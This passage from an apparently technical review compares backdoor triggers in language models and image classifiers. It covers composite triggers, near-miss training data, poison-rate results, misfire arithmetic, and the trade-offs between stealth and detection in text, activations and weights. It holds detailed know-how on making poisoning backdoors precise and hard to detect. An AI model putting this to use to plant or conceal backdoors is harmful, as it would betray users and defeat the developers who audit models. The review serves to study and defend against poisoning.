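Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using a trigger made of two ordinary words, one in the instruction and one in the text the instruction applies to. The payload was meant to appear only when both words were in the right places. To teach the model this, the researchers first added near-misses to the training data that contained only one trigger word and were paired with the correct output. The backdoor still fired when both words were in the same part of the prompt, so they added three more types of near-miss with words in the wrong places.

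The table gives results for three sizes of LLaMA on an emotion-labelling task. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate, and the second is the highest false activation rate across seven types of near-miss.

| Poison rate | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 17%, 3.0% | 16%, 2.5% | 16%, 1.8% |
| 1% | 28%, 16.7% | 70%, 24.4% | 51%, 39.4% |
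| 3% | 100%, 2.1% | 90%, 3.6% | 97%, 2.9% |
| 5% | 98%, 0.7% | 100%, 1.5% | 50%, 0.9% |
| 10% | 100%, 1.7% | 98%, 2.7% | 100%, 1.2% |

At a poison rate of 10%, the backdoor was about as precise as this test can measure, since a clean model gives the planted label by mistake at similar rates. At 1%, the largest model had mostly learned the trigger's second word, which alone produced the payload 39% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the first word alone and 51% for both together.

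Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poisoned data. But as the poison rate rose, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 97% to 50% and then climbed to 100%, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of size.

Near-misses accounted for much of the difference. On another model, GPT-J, the first word alone produced the payload 35% of the time when there were half as many near-misses of each type as poisoned examples, and 3.4% of the time when there were equally many. More near-misses sometimes lowered the attack success rate slightly.

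Near-misses also make the training data more conspicuous. With five types of near-miss, an attacker who poisons 3% of the data adds near-misses equal to another 15% of the original data. Each near-miss has a correct output but still contains an inserted word. These insertions hardly matter to a publisher who controls the data, but they could expose an outsider who only contributes to it.

The number of possible near-misses grows quickly. A trigger with $n$ conditions has

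$$2^n - 2$$

incomplete versions, which is 2 for two conditions, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten. The designer may not need all of them, but the model still has to learn each condition. Kaneko found that the number of training examples needed for an accurate backdoor rose with the number of required strings. When Huang and colleagues combined a word with a red square in an image, the word alone sometimes produced the payload more than 60% of the time, while the square alone almost never did.

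Extra conditions don't make a backdoor harder to remove, either. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) merged backdoored models with clean ones and added harmless background information to the prompt. This defence also worked well against backdoors that required several triggers.

#### When can the probabilities be multiplied?

Suppose "violin" and "orchestra" each appear in 1% of queries. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of 1%, or ten queries in 100,000. In real questions they tend to occur together. The general rule is

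$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of the second word given the first. If 30% of the queries about violins also mention an orchestra, both words appear in 300 queries per 100,000, thirty times the first estimate. Multiplying the separate probabilities is valid only if one word's presence tells you nothing about the other's, in the population of queries that matters.

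Misfire rates in the tool-use study were far higher than multiplying the word frequencies would predict. If each word appeared independently in 1% of queries, two-word triggers would misfire on 0.01% of them, but they misfired on 0.2–0.3%. Five-word triggers would misfire once in ten billion queries, but the measured rate was one in a thousand. The researchers chose words that naturally occur together, so the words were unlikely to be independent. The gap doesn't cleanly measure correlation, though, because the study counted misfires rather than how often the words appeared together, and some misfires may have had nothing to do with the trigger words.

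The same arithmetic applies to the inputs that the attacker wants to affect. If each of five words appears in 80% of those inputs and the words are independent, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, contain all five. The tool-use study reports a success rate of about 98% for five-word triggers, but only on queries that contain the complete trigger. At that rate, the backdoor in this example would affect about 32% of the intended inputs. Correlation between the words would raise both that share and the number of accidental activations.

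#### Are longer triggers better?

Studies disagree about whether longer triggers work better and misfire less. In the tool-use study, longer triggers worked more often and misfired less. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* also found that long phrases rarely misfired, but that they could reduce attack success. *ELBA-Bench* reports that phrases and sentences misfired more than single triggers.

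Different test inputs may explain part of the disagreement. A long phrase contains more fragments that might activate the backdoor on their own, so it has more chances to misfire when the test inputs include fragments. General queries rarely contain even one distinctive fragment, so the same phrase looks precise when tested on them.

### Stealth in one place can mean exposure in another

The clearest evidence on stealth comes from image classifiers, not language models. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how stealthy ten attacks were in the input image, the features the model computes from it, and the model's parameters. No family of attacks was stealthy in all three.

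Attacks that slightly warp an image or reduce its range of colours barely changed its appearance but left moderate to large traces in the model's parameters. Attacks that keep the poisoned images' correct labels left small traces in the parameters but changed the image a lot. A third family of attacks tries to give triggered and clean images similar features inside the model. These attacks left small traces in the features but often failed. One of them worked only 30% of the time on a standard set of small photographs at a poison rate of 5%.

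Two measures of the same trace can give conflicting results. A small bright patch scores well on the total change to an image, because it covers few pixels, but badly on the largest change to any single pixel.

A backdoor can also look stealthy because it doesn't work. On one dataset, the colour-reduction attack succeeded 98% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, and the distance between triggered and clean features was 1.36. At a poison rate of 0.3%, it succeeded less than 5% of the time and the distance was 0.05. Judged by that distance alone, the failed attack would seem better hidden. In language models, however, a trigger can remain detectable after its backdoor stops working. In one case from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the backdoor no longer worked, but the method still ranked the trigger first.

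Text, internal activations and weights are the obvious counterparts in a language model, but the results may not carry over, because the image attacks have no exact equivalents in text. Even among image models, the attack rankings weren't stable. On the feature measures, the rankings for two models of similar design had a correlation of 0.73, but the correlation between one of them and a model of a different design was 0.35.

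### The four kinds compared

The table below separates stealth in the input text from stealth in the trained model. Judgements marked "M" are based on measurements of language models, and those marked "A" are based on argument.

| Trigger | Stealth in the text | Stealth in the model | Generalisation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-token | Poor for rare strings, better for ordinary sentences (M) | Poor in small models, where the weights revealed trigger tokens (M); unknown in large ones | Fragments and similar phrases often work, but which ones is hard to predict (M) | Good on general text, poor on near-misses unless the training data include them (M) |
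| Pattern | Good against human readers (M) | Probably better than for fixed tokens, because no single word is responsible (A) | Works on most new texts that fit the pattern (M) | Often poor, with misfires on 12–18% of texts in one comparison (M) |
| Learned | Good if the search rewards natural wording (M) | Similar to fixed tokens if the search settles on one phrase, probably better if the wording varies (A) | Ranges from under half of new rewrites to about 90% of new texts (M) | Mixed, and accidental triggers can be hard to list in advance (M) |
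| Semantic | Good in the question, but the answer may reveal the slant (M) | Mixed, since related prompts changed the activations in one test (M) | Works on new questions about the topic (M), and perhaps on ones that don't name it (A) | Little effect on neighbouring topics (M), but no control over who activates it (A) |

The entries marked "M" come from different models, payloads and test inputs, so they can be roughly compared within a column but not ranked. The evidence is weakest for stealth in the model, where few studies compare different kinds of trigger.

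### Laws, or limits of present methods?

Some of these trade-offs follow from logic. Adding a condition to a trigger can never increase the number of texts that qualify, because a text that meets both conditions also meets each one separately. The extra condition reduces accidental activations, but it can also exclude texts that the attacker wants to affect. The statistical result on rarity is weaker, because the damage from a common trigger is unavoidable only under the theorem's assumptions.

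Kaneko's theorem limits how secret a backdoor can be. If a defender can learn the attacker's rule from labelled examples, making the backdoor more precise also makes the defender's copy of the rule more precise. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read it if it is part of the input and can learn the resulting rule from examples if it affects only the labels.

The theorem doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the training process, tailor the training inputs to a secret rule, or have the model consult an outside service.

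Other trade-offs look more like limits of current methods. Fragments of a trigger often activate a backdoor, but training on near misses can largely prevent this. Style triggers misfired on 18% of texts in Kaneko's tests, but on at most 2.5% in the recent work on natural styles, which used a different training objective. This improvement suggests that the 18% rate isn't inherent to style triggers, though even 2.5% would mean 2,500 accidental activations per 100,000 queries.

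The best evidence that a trigger can be both broad and bounded again comes from image classifiers. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poisoned each model with a single trigger pattern, then tested it on patterns that were not in its training data. They measured the *trigger generalisation gap*, the drop in average success rate from the trained pattern to the new ones. At a poison rate of 1%, the new patterns worked 92.9–99.9% of the time across 25 combinations of dataset and model, and the gap was never more than 3.5 percentage points.

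The researchers selected new patterns that a separate model represented in much the same way as the trained pattern. In one experiment, the selected patterns worked 97.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for random patterns from the same limited range and 10.1% for patterns from outside that range, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten labels.

Feng and colleagues explain this geometrically. Let $d$ be the distance between the average internal representations of images with the new pattern and with the trained one, and let $r$ be the radius around the new average that contains nearly all images with the new pattern. At the trained pattern's average, the planted label leads its nearest rival by a score of $\gamma$. If no score can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the new pattern is sure to work on nearly all images when

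$$d + r < \frac{\gamma}{2L}.$$

The condition includes a factor of 2 because the planted label's score can fall while the rival label's score rises. It is sufficient but not necessary, so some patterns beyond this distance may also work. A backdoor can therefore respond to a whole region around its trained trigger and still have a boundary. But anything else inside that region would also activate it, even if the designer didn't want it to.

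This attack doesn't achieve all three aims either. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points at that poison rate. The changes to the images were hard to see, but defences that reshaped the model's internal features suppressed the new patterns far better than defences that cleaned the images. The study also didn't look for harmless images that might fall inside the region by chance.

A similar region may be harder to create in text, where a designer can't adjust words in small steps.
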